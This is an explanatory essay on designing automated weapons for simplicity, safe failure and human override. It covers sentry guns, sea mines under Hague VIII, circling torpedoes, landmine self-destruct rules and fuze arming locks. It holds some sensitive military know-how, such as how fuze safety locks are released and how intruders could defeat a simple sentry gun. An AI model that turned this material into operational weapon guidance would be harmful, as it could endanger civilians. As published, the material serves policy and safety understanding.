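# Design principles for lethal automated weapons: simplicity, safe failure and human override

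## What the three principles ask of a weapon

An automated weapon fires or detonates when preset conditions are met, without a person ordering that particular shot. Examples include a sea mine that explodes when a hull brushes it and a drone whose software picks out a vehicle and dives on it. Such weapons can go wrong in ways that a rifle does not, because nobody is watching the target through a sight at the moment of firing. Engineers, officers and diplomats who worry about this often urge three design rules: the weapon should be simple, it should stop working when something goes wrong, and it should have an off switch that people can easily reach.

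Each principle requires giving up some military advantage, as a simple hypothetical weapon shows. Suppose an army stores ammunition behind a wire fence and mounts a machine gun on a post just inside the fence. A motion sensor covers a strip of bare ground outside. If anything moves in the strip, a motor turns the gun towards it and the gun fires. The guards sit in a hut some distance away.

Real guns of this sort are more elaborate. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can use computer vision to detect and fire at people up to 3 kilometres away, and that the South Korean military has reportedly tested on the border with North Korea. A remote operator normally controls it, according to StrategyPage (2020).

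### From detection to firing

An attack has four steps: detecting an object, identifying what it is, selecting it as the target, and engaging it, which means using force against it. One engagement is one use of force against one target. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) divides the sequence slightly differently, listing acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets as the "critical functions". A machine can perform any of these steps, well or badly. On the fence gun, the sensor detects, and the motor and trigger engage. The two middle steps hardly exist, because the gun is wired to treat anything that moves as an intruder and therefore as a target.

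Most of the argument is about target selection. The US directive on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as semi-autonomous so long as an operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. Selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough. The machine may still find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and guide the munition to the target. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, which can carry out the rest of an attack by itself, including the final strike, once a human has selected the target. It is semi-autonomous under the directive because a human makes that selection.

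An autonomous weapon, by contrast, is an automated weapon that selects and attacks targets without human action after someone activates it (the US directive uses nearly the same words). The fence gun qualifies even though it is crude, which surprises people because "autonomous" suggests something clever in ordinary speech. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) observed that people tend to say "automatic" for simple threshold devices such as toasters and mines, "automated" for more complex machines that follow rules, and sometimes keep "autonomous" for machines that learn. He added that a machine's complexity is independent of how closely anyone controls it; a mine, for example, is about as simple as a weapon gets, and nobody supervises it.

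Even specialists use "autonomous" and "automated" inconsistently. PAX's *Where to Draw the Line* (2021) notes that some manufacturers have called their products autonomous where "automated" would be more precise, and vice versa. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that drafts text there has had to work out its own characterisation of these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that international forums still had no agreed definition in March 2026.

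A person's role while the weapon is running is separate from what the weapon can do. The guards could wire the fence gun so that it turns and aims but fires only when someone in the hut presses a button. This is approval of each shot, or "human in the loop". They could instead let the gun fire by itself while someone watches a screen and can stop it, which is supervised operation, or "human on the loop". If the guard falls asleep, the supervised gun will still fire, but the gun that needs approval won't. With no screen or switch, the human is "out of the loop" until somebody goes to the fence to check.

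Under the US definition, a supervised weapon is still autonomous because it needs no further input to attack. But the loop labels can be misleading. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes loitering weapons, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target. In what SIPRI calls their human-in-the-loop mode, an operator supervises the system and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. This sounds more like supervision than approval, so it is worth asking of any weapon what happens when the human does nothing.

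### Why armies want automation at all

The most obvious reason to automate a weapon is speed of reaction. A sensor wired to a trigger responds in a fraction of a second, while a guard has to look, understand and then fire. The difference may not matter much against a person walking towards a fence, but it can be all the time available against an incoming missile.

Endurance is how long a weapon can keep watch or stay in the air. Stilwell's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ* quotes a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, which made an earlier Korean border gun, as saying that soldiers fall asleep or lose concentration but the robot does not. The company had an interest in selling the robot, but his point about night watches is hard to dispute. Among loitering weapons, SIPRI found endurance ranging from 10 minutes for the small American Switchblade to 9 hours for the Israeli Harpy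 NG.

An enemy can also jam a weapon by using radio noise to drown out the signal between it and its operator. Losing that connection for any reason, whether it runs by radio or cable, is called lost link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats the link as the one critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. A weapon that needs no link is not vulnerable to this kind of jamming.

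The last quality is the number of weapons that one operator can run. CSIS estimates that a single first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. StrategyPage reports that one operator handles several Super aEgis guns at the Korean border. A fence gun with no human in the loop needs someone to reload it but no operator.

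### Two ways to be wrong

An unintended engagement is an attack on something that the people responsible did not mean to attack, such as the fence gun shooting a farmer who is looking for his dog. In a failure to engage, the weapon does not fire when it should, so a saboteur might reach the ammunition.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose the sensor scores every movement from 0 to 100, based on size and speed. Deer score from 20 to 60 and people from 40 to 90, with both evenly spread across their ranges. If the guards set the gun to fire at 40 and above, it fires on every intruder but also on half the deer. If they raise the setting to 60, it fires on no deer but misses 40 per cent of intruders. At 50, it fires on a quarter of the deer and misses a fifth of the intruders. Because the two ranges overlap, no setting removes both errors,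 and the guards must choose how much of each to accept.

A better sensor would separate the ranges of scores further and reduce both errors together, which is the case for cleverer weapons. But it would still give the farmer the same score as a saboteur, because they differ only in intent.

The US directive addresses this trade-off in its glossary, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

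The South Korean army has experienced both errors at the North Korean border, with guns that people fire. In May 2020, after shots came from the direction of a North Korean guard post, a battalion commander ordered return fire at 7:56 a.m. From 8:01 to 8:04, soldiers tried to fire a K-6 heavy machine gun by remote control and attempted emergency repairs three times, but the gun did not fire. Its firing pin had broken, Asia Business Daily reported. StrategyPage identifies the gun as a Super aEgis. Five years later, a soldier at a border post accidentally fired a single K-6 round towards the North, and the military had to broadcast an explanation across the border, according to The Korea Times' *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border* (2025).

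Standard practice is to keep these guns loaded so that soldiers can respond at once. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in July that one border unit had revised its guard policy, apparently to prevent accidental discharges, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not known about the change. An unloaded gun cannot go off by mistake, but soldiers cannot return fire with it until somebody loads it.

### Simplicity

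A weapon satisfies the first principle, simplicity, if its conditions for firing are so few, and its surroundings so limited, that the people who build and use it can predict what it will do and test their predictions.

For the fence gun, simplicity means perhaps three yes-or-no conditions: a guard has turned the arming key, something is moving, and the barrel points within a fixed arc. These make eight combinations, and a technician can test them all in a morning. Suppose the designers add weather settings, a friend-or-foe badge reader, a daylight mode and other features until there are twenty conditions, which is still far fewer than real software has. Twenty conditions make 1,048,576 combinations, and testing one a minute, day and night, would take two years.

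What the guard force loses is discrimination. The three-condition gun fires at whatever moves, and it is predictable precisely in that sense. So the guards have to make the surroundings simple too, with a second fence to keep animals and farmers out of the strip and a rule that no patrol goes there while the key is turned. Scharre makes the general point that simpler systems are easier to predict but work in a narrower range of environments. The weapons already in use when ICRC held its meeting in 2014 fit this pattern. They mostly sat in fixed positions, in unpopulated and fairly predictable places, and attacked objects such as vehicles. (The fence gun, which shoots people, is the awkward exception to that last habit.)

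The enemy can also predict what a simple gun will do. An intruder who knows its rule can crawl too slowly to trip the sensor, or wave a sheet on a pole to draw fire until the magazine is empty.

### Safe failure

Safe failure means that a fault, a lost signal or an expired timer leaves the weapon unable to fire, so that the failure itself harms nobody. In a fail-deadly design, the same fault or lost signal makes the weapon fire or leaves it able to fire.

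The fence gun can be wired to fail safe or fail deadly. In the safe version, an electromagnet must hold the firing circuit closed, so a power cut opens it. A cable from the hut carries a heartbeat signal, which might pulse once a second and disarm the gun after five missed pulses. The gun also runs on a battery that lasts three days, so if the guards flee and nobody changes it, the gun shuts down (self-deactivation). In the fail-deadly version, the gun stays armed when the signal stops, on the assumption that anyone who cuts the cable at night is most likely an intruder.

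That theory has some merit, because safe failure makes the gun easier to disable. An intruder with pliers, a lightning strike or a mouse can now switch it off. If the guards lengthen the grace period from five seconds to five minutes, the gun will keep working through brief faults, but it will also stay armed for five minutes after the hut has lost all contact with it. Safe failure also shortens the time the gun can run unattended, because somebody has to keep bringing it fresh batteries.

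A weapon that fails inert can also allow harm by leaving what it guards unprotected. A fence gun that shuts down hurts nobody itself, but the guards put it there because of what a saboteur could do in an ammunition store. The danger is greater with an interceptor, a missile or shell meant to destroy an incoming weapon. If it shuts down when its link drops, the incoming missile hits the people the interceptor was supposed to protect. The value of safe failure therefore depends on what the weapon is guarding and whether anything else can do the job while it is down.

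The designers can also choose a response between firing and shutting down. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the US directive requires it to break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. For the fence gun, that would mean sounding an alarm in the hut and holding fire until a guard answered. This works only if the cable is intact and the guard is awake.

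### Human override

An override is any way for a person to stop or redirect a weapon that is already active. The simplest kind is a kill switch, which only stops it. Weapons need an override because a person may notice something the designers missed. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), the first role of human control over weapons is to act as a fail-safe that prevents breaches of the laws of war.

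The switch has to work in time. The K-6 fires 600 rounds a minute, or ten a second. If the fence gun fires continuously at that rate and the guard takes five seconds to look up, understand that the figure on the screen is a farmer, and hit the switch, the gun will have fired fifty rounds. Scharre argues that a person watching a machine may not prevent the failure but can limit the damage, which depends on how long the fault goes uncorrected. To make the override worth having, the guards could limit the gun to one short burst followed by a ten-second pause, but they would then respond more slowly to a group of attackers who rush the wire together.

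Requiring approval for each shot prevents the fifty rounds but takes up the operator's time. A guard who needs twenty seconds to check an alarm can clear three a minute. If ten guns each raise one alarm a minute, as they might on a windy night, the guard is seven behind after the first minute and falls further behind each minute, and will be tempted to press "approve" without looking. Even a guard with time to look may defer to the machine if the screen has already drawn a red box round the farmer and labelled it INTRUDER. This tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence is called automation bias, and putting a switch within easy reach does not reduce it.

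The override also needs a working link, so it is weakest against an enemy who jams it. If the cable fails and the gun stays armed, the gun is operating unsupervised without anyone having chosen that. The heartbeat signal is meant to prevent this. But if the gun's safety timer is in the same box in the hut as the kill switch and the video screen, one fire in that box can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that people had assumed were independent. Putting the timer in the gun, on its own power supply, lets it disarm the gun whatever happens in the hut.

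## Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless, from 1907 to the 1996 landmine rules

The automatic contact mine, the most common sea mine of the early twentieth century, is a floating case of explosive that goes off when a hull strikes it. The design is very simple, but nobody can monitor or override the mine once the minelayer has sailed away. Of the three design principles, only safe failure can then protect a passing ship, and governments wrote it into a treaty in 1907.

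### The Hague rules

Russia and Japan used mines heavily in their war of 1904–05. Storms and poor moorings set some adrift in the Yellow Sea, where they destroyed neutral merchant ships, according to Merrill's *Sea Mines, The Submarines’ Adversary and Weapon*. Chinese delegates told the 1907 Hague peace conference that mines from the war had killed five or six hundred of their countrymen.

The conference produced Hague VIII, a convention on contact mines. Under it, a drifting mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. A moored mine, which floats on a cable above an anchor, must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

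The one-hour limit is a compromise. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, explains that the limit gives a warship time to escape its pursuers behind a trail of mines, while sparing ships that come along later. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour. If it stayed live for 30 days, it could drift 1,440. One draft at the conference would have allowed two hours.

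A moored mine's cable can serve as its safety device. The mine pulls upwards against its anchor, and the tension in the cable holds a spring-loaded switch closed. If the cable breaks, the tension is lost and the spring opens the firing circuit. The fence gun's electromagnet works on the same principle, but a mine's spring may have sat in salt water for years before it has to move.

### What the navies left themselves free to do

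According to Chatham House, established naval powers at the conference hoped to ban mines, especially drifting ones, while rising powers wanted to keep a cheap weapon for blockades and for slowing a pursuer. Germany's delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, told the conference that conscience, good sense and a sense of duty would be the surest guides for sailors.

Under the 1907 convention, governments whose mines could not yet meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no date. The convention also set no fixed time limit for moored mines that stayed on their cables. The parties promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". They also had to warn shipping of minefields they no longer watched, but only as soon as military needs allowed. The convention banned laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting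 commercial shipping, but Merrill points out that a government could avoid this ban just by claiming some other purpose.

The widest gap was a clause under which the convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. Plotnikov (2025) notes in *International Law on Naval Mines* that Russia never did, so the convention strictly bound nobody in a war that included Russia. Governments had also agreed to reopen the question after some years, but the First World War began before they did, and they have not revised the text since.

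More than 300,000 mines sank or damaged over 950 ships in that war, by Merrill's count, and the Allies alone lost 586 merchant ships to them. These losses do not show how well navies followed the rules on becoming harmless, because a mine that sinks a freighter while still moored breaks neither of the rules on drifting mines. The direct evidence on compliance is patchier. German forces mining the waters off England relied on moored mines, with an occasional drifting one, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925). In September 1914 Italy protested to Austria that floating mines had destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. The Ottoman defenders of the Dardanelles fished drifting Russian mines out of the Bosporus, refurbished them and laid them again, so these mines were at least in good enough condition to reuse after drifting.

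Many mines also became harmless by accident. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 73,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to stop German submarines. When sweepers cleared the field months later, after the war, only 43 per cent of the mines still worked, according to a 1934 article that Merrill quotes. For the navy this was a large-scale failure to engage, and it did little to help the sweepers, who could not tell from the surface which mines were dead.

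In the Second World War, Britain accused Germany of mining trade routes without proper warning and of laying mines off English ports purely to interrupt shipping. Germany used the wording of the 1907 convention to answer that it alone could judge when military needs allowed a warning, and that interrupting commerce was not its sole purpose. By then, navies also had magnetic mines, which sense a steel hull without touching it and which the convention does not mention. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed that the 1907 controls were inadequate.

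### Mines adrift in the Black Sea

The rule on broken moorings became relevant again in 2022, when navigation warnings reported mines drifting in the shipping lanes of the western Black Sea. *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo, 2024) says they were probably contact mines that had broken loose. It is harder to establish who laid them, and the rule is difficult to enforce without knowing that. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia seized Ukrainian mines when it occupied Crimea in 2014, so even a mine of a known Ukrainian type might have come from either side, as Plotnikov notes.

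Lawyers have tried to draw broader principles from Hague VIII. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, takes from the San Remo Manual, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, the principle that a warring party must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. The principle applies however the mine detects a ship. Plotnikov applies similar reasoning to a drone anchored off an enemy coast, whose artificial intelligence is programmed to attack vessels that match an enemy warship. He argues that the country that placed the drone would have to remove it once the war ended, just as Hague VIII requires for mines.

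According to the Chatham House summary, however, a mine that can discriminate should be programmed to attack only legitimate targets, and so need not become inactive when it breaks loose. This argument depends on the mine's sensors working as well in a busy shipping lane as in the harbour mouth its makers set them for, and on the war still being under way. A mine that drifts after a ceasefire and correctly identifies a warship could do more harm than one that hits a trawler by mistake.

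### Torpedoes that came back

Hague VIII required torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed their target. This protected bystanders, but not a submarine crew whose own torpedo circled back while it was still running.

American torpedoes of the Second World War steered by gyroscope, a spinning wheel that kept pointing the same way when the torpedo turned. If the torpedo swung off course, a linkage moved the rudder to correct it. If the gyroscope failed or the rudder jammed to one side, the torpedo ran in a circle back to where it started. By then the warhead was armed, because the safety devices in the fuze prevented arming only during the first part of the run.

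On 26 March 1944, north of Palau, the submarine USS Tullibee fired two torpedoes at a Japanese transport. About two minutes later an explosion sank her. Only one of the 80 men aboard survived, gunner's mate Clifford Kuykendall, who spent the rest of the war as a prisoner in Japan. Nobody saw a torpedo come back, but Kuykendall inferred that one of Tullibee's own had hit her, because no Japanese escort seemed to be in a position to attack. The US Navy could not hear his account until 1945.

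There is less doubt about the loss of USS Tang. On the night of 24–25 October 1944, in the Taiwan Strait, Tang was attacking a convoy on the surface and fired the last of her 24 torpedoes. It broke the surface, curved left and headed back. Her captain, Richard O'Kane, ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but the torpedo hit Tang less than half a minute after firing. Seventy-eight men died and nine survived, including O'Kane. The people on the bridge had noticed and understood the fault at once, but they had no way to switch the torpedo off.

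To keep a torpedo from circling back and hitting the vessel that fired it, designers added a device that measures how far the torpedo has turned from its launch course. Past a set angle, the device stops the motor or blocks the warhead from firing. A torpedo running in a circle with a radius of 100 metres is farthest from its launch point, at 200 metres, when it has turned 180 degrees, and it gets closer as it turns further. A cut-off slightly short of 180 degrees therefore stops the torpedo near its greatest distance from the launch point.

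The device must sense direction independently of the gyroscope that steers the torpedo. If the device and the steering share a gyroscope that drifts with the turn, it will indicate a straight run, so the steering will not correct the turn and the device will not shut the torpedo down. If a torpedo starts by accident inside its tube, the crew can turn the submarine around, and the torpedo with it. A working device will then shut the torpedo down.

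A limit on how far a torpedo can turn rules out some second attacks by homing torpedoes, which find their targets by sound and may need to double back after a miss. The limit does not hinder a straight-running torpedo, which has no reason to turn half a circle.

### The 1996 standard for landmines

Expiry became a pressing question for land mines once armies could scatter them from aircraft, rockets and artillery shells. A pilot who drops several hundred mines in one pass cannot map exactly where each one landed, the way a soldier burying them by hand can.

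The CCW's landmine rules, as revised by governments in 1996, distinguish two ways for a mine to expire. A self-destructing mine blows itself up at a set time. A self-deactivating mine stops working because a part it needs, usually the battery, irreversibly runs down. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), anti-personnel mines must either lie in clearly marked and protected minefields or have both mechanisms. Those delivered by aircraft, artillery or missile must have both mechanisms wherever they land.

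*Amended Protocol II* also obliges the parties to comply strictly with a technical annex, which sets numerical limits that the Hague text lacked. No more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines that an army delivers remotely may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a back-up, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

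Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct, but no more than ten may still work on day 120. The back-up, a battery that runs down, must therefore disable at least 990 of those 1,000, which means it may fail in at most 1 per cent of them. If a better timer left only 200 mines that failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in 5 per cent of them and the total would still be ten.

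Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If one mine in every 200 has a manufacturing fault that defeats both mechanisms, 50 of the 10,000 will stay live, five times the limit, however well the timers and batteries work in the rest. A good design reduces this danger by making the mine need battery power to fire, so that if the battery dies early, neither the timer nor a footstep can set off the charge.

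Deminers have to plan for all 1,000 mines, because they cannot see how much charge is left in a battery and so cannot tell the ten mines that may kill them from the 990 that will not. The count may be higher, because the annex's percentages cover only activated mines. A mine that landed badly and never armed falls outside both limits, though it still contains explosive. The protocol does forbid fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tries to move the mine, if the device can still work after the mine has deactivated.

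The percentages apply only to anti-personnel mines. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires timers and back-ups "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate.

### Claims, tests and minefields

In January 2020 the U.S. Department of Defense estimated the chance of an American landmine still being active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. That rate would be far lower than the annex allows, but the department was defending its own weapons, and its statement did not describe the tests behind the figure.

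Auditors working for the US Congress reported in 2002 that American forces had laid about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. In one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors, a contractor had found well over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. Those alone were roughly 1 per cent of all the mines laid, so the true failure rate was probably higher, though it could still be well within the annex's 10 per cent limit.

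The Kuwaiti finding does not disprove the Pentagon's number. The Pentagon was estimating how many mines could still explode when someone stepped on or drove over them, while the contractor was counting all the mines present, most or all of which may have had flat batteries. But a farmer who wants to use his field again needs few mines left in it, whether or not they can still explode.

Expiring mines have made clearance at sea much easier at least once. The United States mined the approaches to North Vietnam's ports in 1972 and agreed in 1973 to clear them. By the time sweeping began, most of the mines had already become harmless on their own, according to War on the Rocks.

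### Temporary obstacles and lasting barriers

An attacking army has its own reasons to want mines that expire. It can scatter them across an enemy's line of retreat or along an exposed flank, hold the enemy there for two days, and send its own vehicles over the same ground on the third. The Defense Department makes this argument in its 2020 statement, citing the ability "to deny terrain temporarily" and so shape an enemy's movements. It also describes mines as a way to delay a larger force and keep it from outflanking friendly troops.

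The treaty standard alone would not make such an advance safe. Under the annex, up to 1,000 of the 10,000 mines could still be live on day 31, because their batteries need not run down until day 120. A commander who plans to drive through the minefield needs mines with a failure rate much closer to the one the Pentagon claims. The enemy can also learn the timer settings and wait for the mines to expire.

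Mines that expire quickly are less suited to a country that expects to defend the same border for years. Suppose it needs 10,000 working mines in place all year and each mine expires after 30 days. It must lay a fresh set about twelve times, or 120,000 mines in all. The annex's limits would allow up to 12,000 of these to remain unexploded at the end of the year. About 3,000 of them could still be live, because the last three sets are less than 120 days old. Once those sets pass that age, at most 120 could be live. The army must also pay for the extra mines and put soldiers in danger each time they return to lay more. Mines without timers would need laying only once, but every one would remain live until somebody removed it.

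*Amended Protocol II* allows mines without timers in marked and guarded fields, which suits a country defending its border. Finland's army similarly says that if it has to use mines, it must place them responsibly, map them precisely and prepare clearance plans, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*, which relays reporting by Deutsche Welle. Fences and maps in effect replace the timer, but they depend on the army still holding the ground, or at least the maps, when the war ends.

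### The Ottawa dispute

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, or Mine Ban Treaty, rejects both approaches. It bans all anti-personnel mines, meaning mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, including those with timers. Its supporters object to what a mine does while it is working. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) calls anti-personnel mines an "inherently indiscriminate" weapon, and a timer does not change that, because until it runs out the mine will explode whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The treaty's definition excludes devices that a soldier fires on command, since a person has looked at the target before firing.

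The counterargument is that duration also matters. A mine that works for 30 days threatens passers-by for less than 0.5 per cent as long as one that works for 20 years. Both arguments are sound, and how much weight each deserves depends on whether mines hurt most of their victims soon after they are laid or years later.

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half as refugees returned to contaminated land. Reliable timers would prevent many injuries of that kind. But in Myanmar, which had the most casualties of any country, newly laid mines drove the increase, and a timer would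 not protect someone who steps on a mine in the first week after it is laid.

Military threats have recently influenced governments more than either argument. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the treaty in 2025 and 2026, the first countries to do so. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ*, which cites Reuters. The National reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. All five countries remain parties to *Amended Protocol II*, so they must still either guard their minefields or use mines with timers.

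Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types. Mediafax reports that Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, argued that his country could not remain bound by rules when its enemy had no restrictions. Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt replied that European governments had set a dangerous precedent for other countries in similarly extreme situations. Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty on 1 May 2026 during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty now has 162 member countries.

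The United States has never joined the Ottawa mine-ban treaty, and its policy has changed with each administration. The 2020 rules let commanders use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, provided the mines had timers and back-ups. President Biden restored the geographic limit in 2022, then approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the restrictions. In his memo, he sought to end the geographic limits and called for new rules within 90 days, according to haqqin.az's *Америка снимет запрет на применение противопехотных мин*, which relays The Washington Post.

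Three months later, US forces may have used mines in or near populated parts of Iran. According to the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, open-source researchers found images that indicate anti-vehicle mines from the air-dropped Gator system. A crew can set Gator mines to self-destruct after as long as 15 days. In a populated area, a family car could detonate one before then.

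## Fuzes and warheads that need several signals before they fire, 1945 to 1990

A timer or a dying battery limits the harm a mine can do after soldiers have laid it. Shells, bombs and missiles are also dangerous before use, because they spend years in depots, trucks and ships' magazines, close to the forces that own them. The fuze, the device that controls when the main charge goes off, has to prevent an explosion during those years and then cause one when the weapon is used.

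Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly had one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident, according to Redington's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024). In the Second World War, designers began to require two mechanisms, each released by a different physical event.

### Two locks and a delay

A conventional warhead contains a large charge that is hard to set off and a tiny, sensitive detonator. While the fuze is safe, a metal barrier sits between them, so a detonator that fires by accident cannot set off the charge. Two locks hold the barrier in place. In a typical artillery fuze, the violent acceleration of firing releases one lock and the spin of the shell releases the other. A shell that falls off a truck hardly spins, and one that rolls down a slope gets no such jolt, so neither accident releases both locks.

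Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, describes a US Navy missile fuze that uses airflow. An electrical signal at launch releases the first lock. A probe then swings out into the airstream, and the pressure pushes a piston that winds a spring and releases the second lock. The spring then turns the explosive parts into line, slowed by an escapement like the one in a clock. This arming delay gives the missile time to get clear of the aircraft or ship. The arming energy comes from the missile's flight, so a missile in a rack has none.

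Many newer fuzes have no barrier. They contain only explosives that are hard to set off, and their detonator needs a high-voltage pulse. The locks are switches that keep power from the capacitor that supplies the pulse. Because a switch can stick closed, designers make at least one of them dynamic, meaning it must keep switching on and off for the capacitor to charge. If it sticks in either position, the fuze stays safe. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) lists requirements for such fuzes that include at least three breaks in the circuit, one of them dynamic.

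### One in a million

The US Navy issued its fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, in June 1967, and the Defense Department's *Fuze, design safety, criteria for* (1970) replaced it. A later revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*, allows at most one fuze in a million to arm or go off before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. While a shell is in the gun barrel, at most one in 10,000 may arm and at most one in a million may explode. Between the barrel and a safe distance, at most one in 1,000 may arm early. The limits loosen roughly as one would expect if a normal launch has already released one of the fuze's two locks.

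Engineers cannot realistically test for a failure rate of one in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that, they would need about three million trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. Fowler gives this as a reason for having two locks, since engineers need to demonstrate a rate of only one in 1,000 for each and the two rates multiply. He also reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 fuze safety devices of one family into service since 1957 without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, this record shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 58,000.

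The standard protects the people who fire the munition, so its limits apply only until the munition is a safe distance from them. Fowler notes that its design requirements normally do not cover the part that detects the target. A missile could therefore meet the one-in-a-million limit and still engage an unintended target on every launch.

### What a second lock buys

Suppose each lock has a 0.001 probability of opening when it should not, and opens properly at launch 98 per cent of the time. An accident requires both locks to fail, so its probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But the shell works only if both locks open, and the probability of that is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent. Adding the second lock therefore makes accidents a thousand times rarer but produces roughly two more duds in every hundred shells. Real requirements allow fewer duds. Fowler cites a reliability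 of 99.5 per cent after 20 years, so each of two locks would have to open properly 99.75 per cent of the time.

As with a landmine's timer and battery, the failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of each lock's dangerous failures come from a cause that opens all the locks together. That cause has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Independent failures add less than 1 in a million, so the total risk is still about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than multiplying the rates suggests.

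| Locks | Accident risk if failures are independent | Accident risk if a tenth share a cause | Works when fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 | 94.1% |

A third lock adds little safety when the locks can fail from a shared cause, yet it produces another 192 duds in every 10,000 shells. The designers would do better to look for the shared cause. To bring the risk with two locks down to two in a million, they would have to cut the proportion of dangerous failures due to it from a tenth to about a thousandth.

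Fowler gives an example of how easily one fault can release two locks. A fuze waits for two electrical signals, one of 15 volts when the crew commits to the launch and one of 10 volts when the missile makes its first manoeuvre. If stray current from the missile's 28-volt power supply gets into both input lines, the fuze reacts as though both events had happened. Stray current would not move a weight that responds only to launch acceleration.

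A practical reason for keeping fuzes simple is that an engineer can list the ways a spring, a weight and a pin might fail, and test each one. Software is much harder to analyse. Redington uses fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. He suggests assuming that a software-controlled trigger always fails, then checking whether the remaining locks meet the limit.

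Small armed drones make the physical locks harder to design. Fowler notes that bomb fuzes are more complex than missile fuzes because a falling bomb goes through fewer events that can happen only after release. A quadcopter poses much the same problem because it takes off about as gently as a soldier lifts a box. It may also return with its munition unused. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, report new US guidance for remotely controlled fuzes that must be both safe and recoverable. They also cite a July 2025 order requiring weapons safety boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones, which leaves little time to look for shared causes of failure.

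*Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) reports that electronics and software have replaced most of the mechanical parts in fuzes, and that some fuzes now use artificial intelligence to detect targets. Janow's slides call for isolating control of the safety features from the munition's other functions. If designers achieve this, an error by the target detector should not be able to release the safety locks while the munition is in storage.

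### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons faced the same two demands with far more at stake. A nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off on command and never at any other time, a formulation that Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits to the writer Eric Schlosser.

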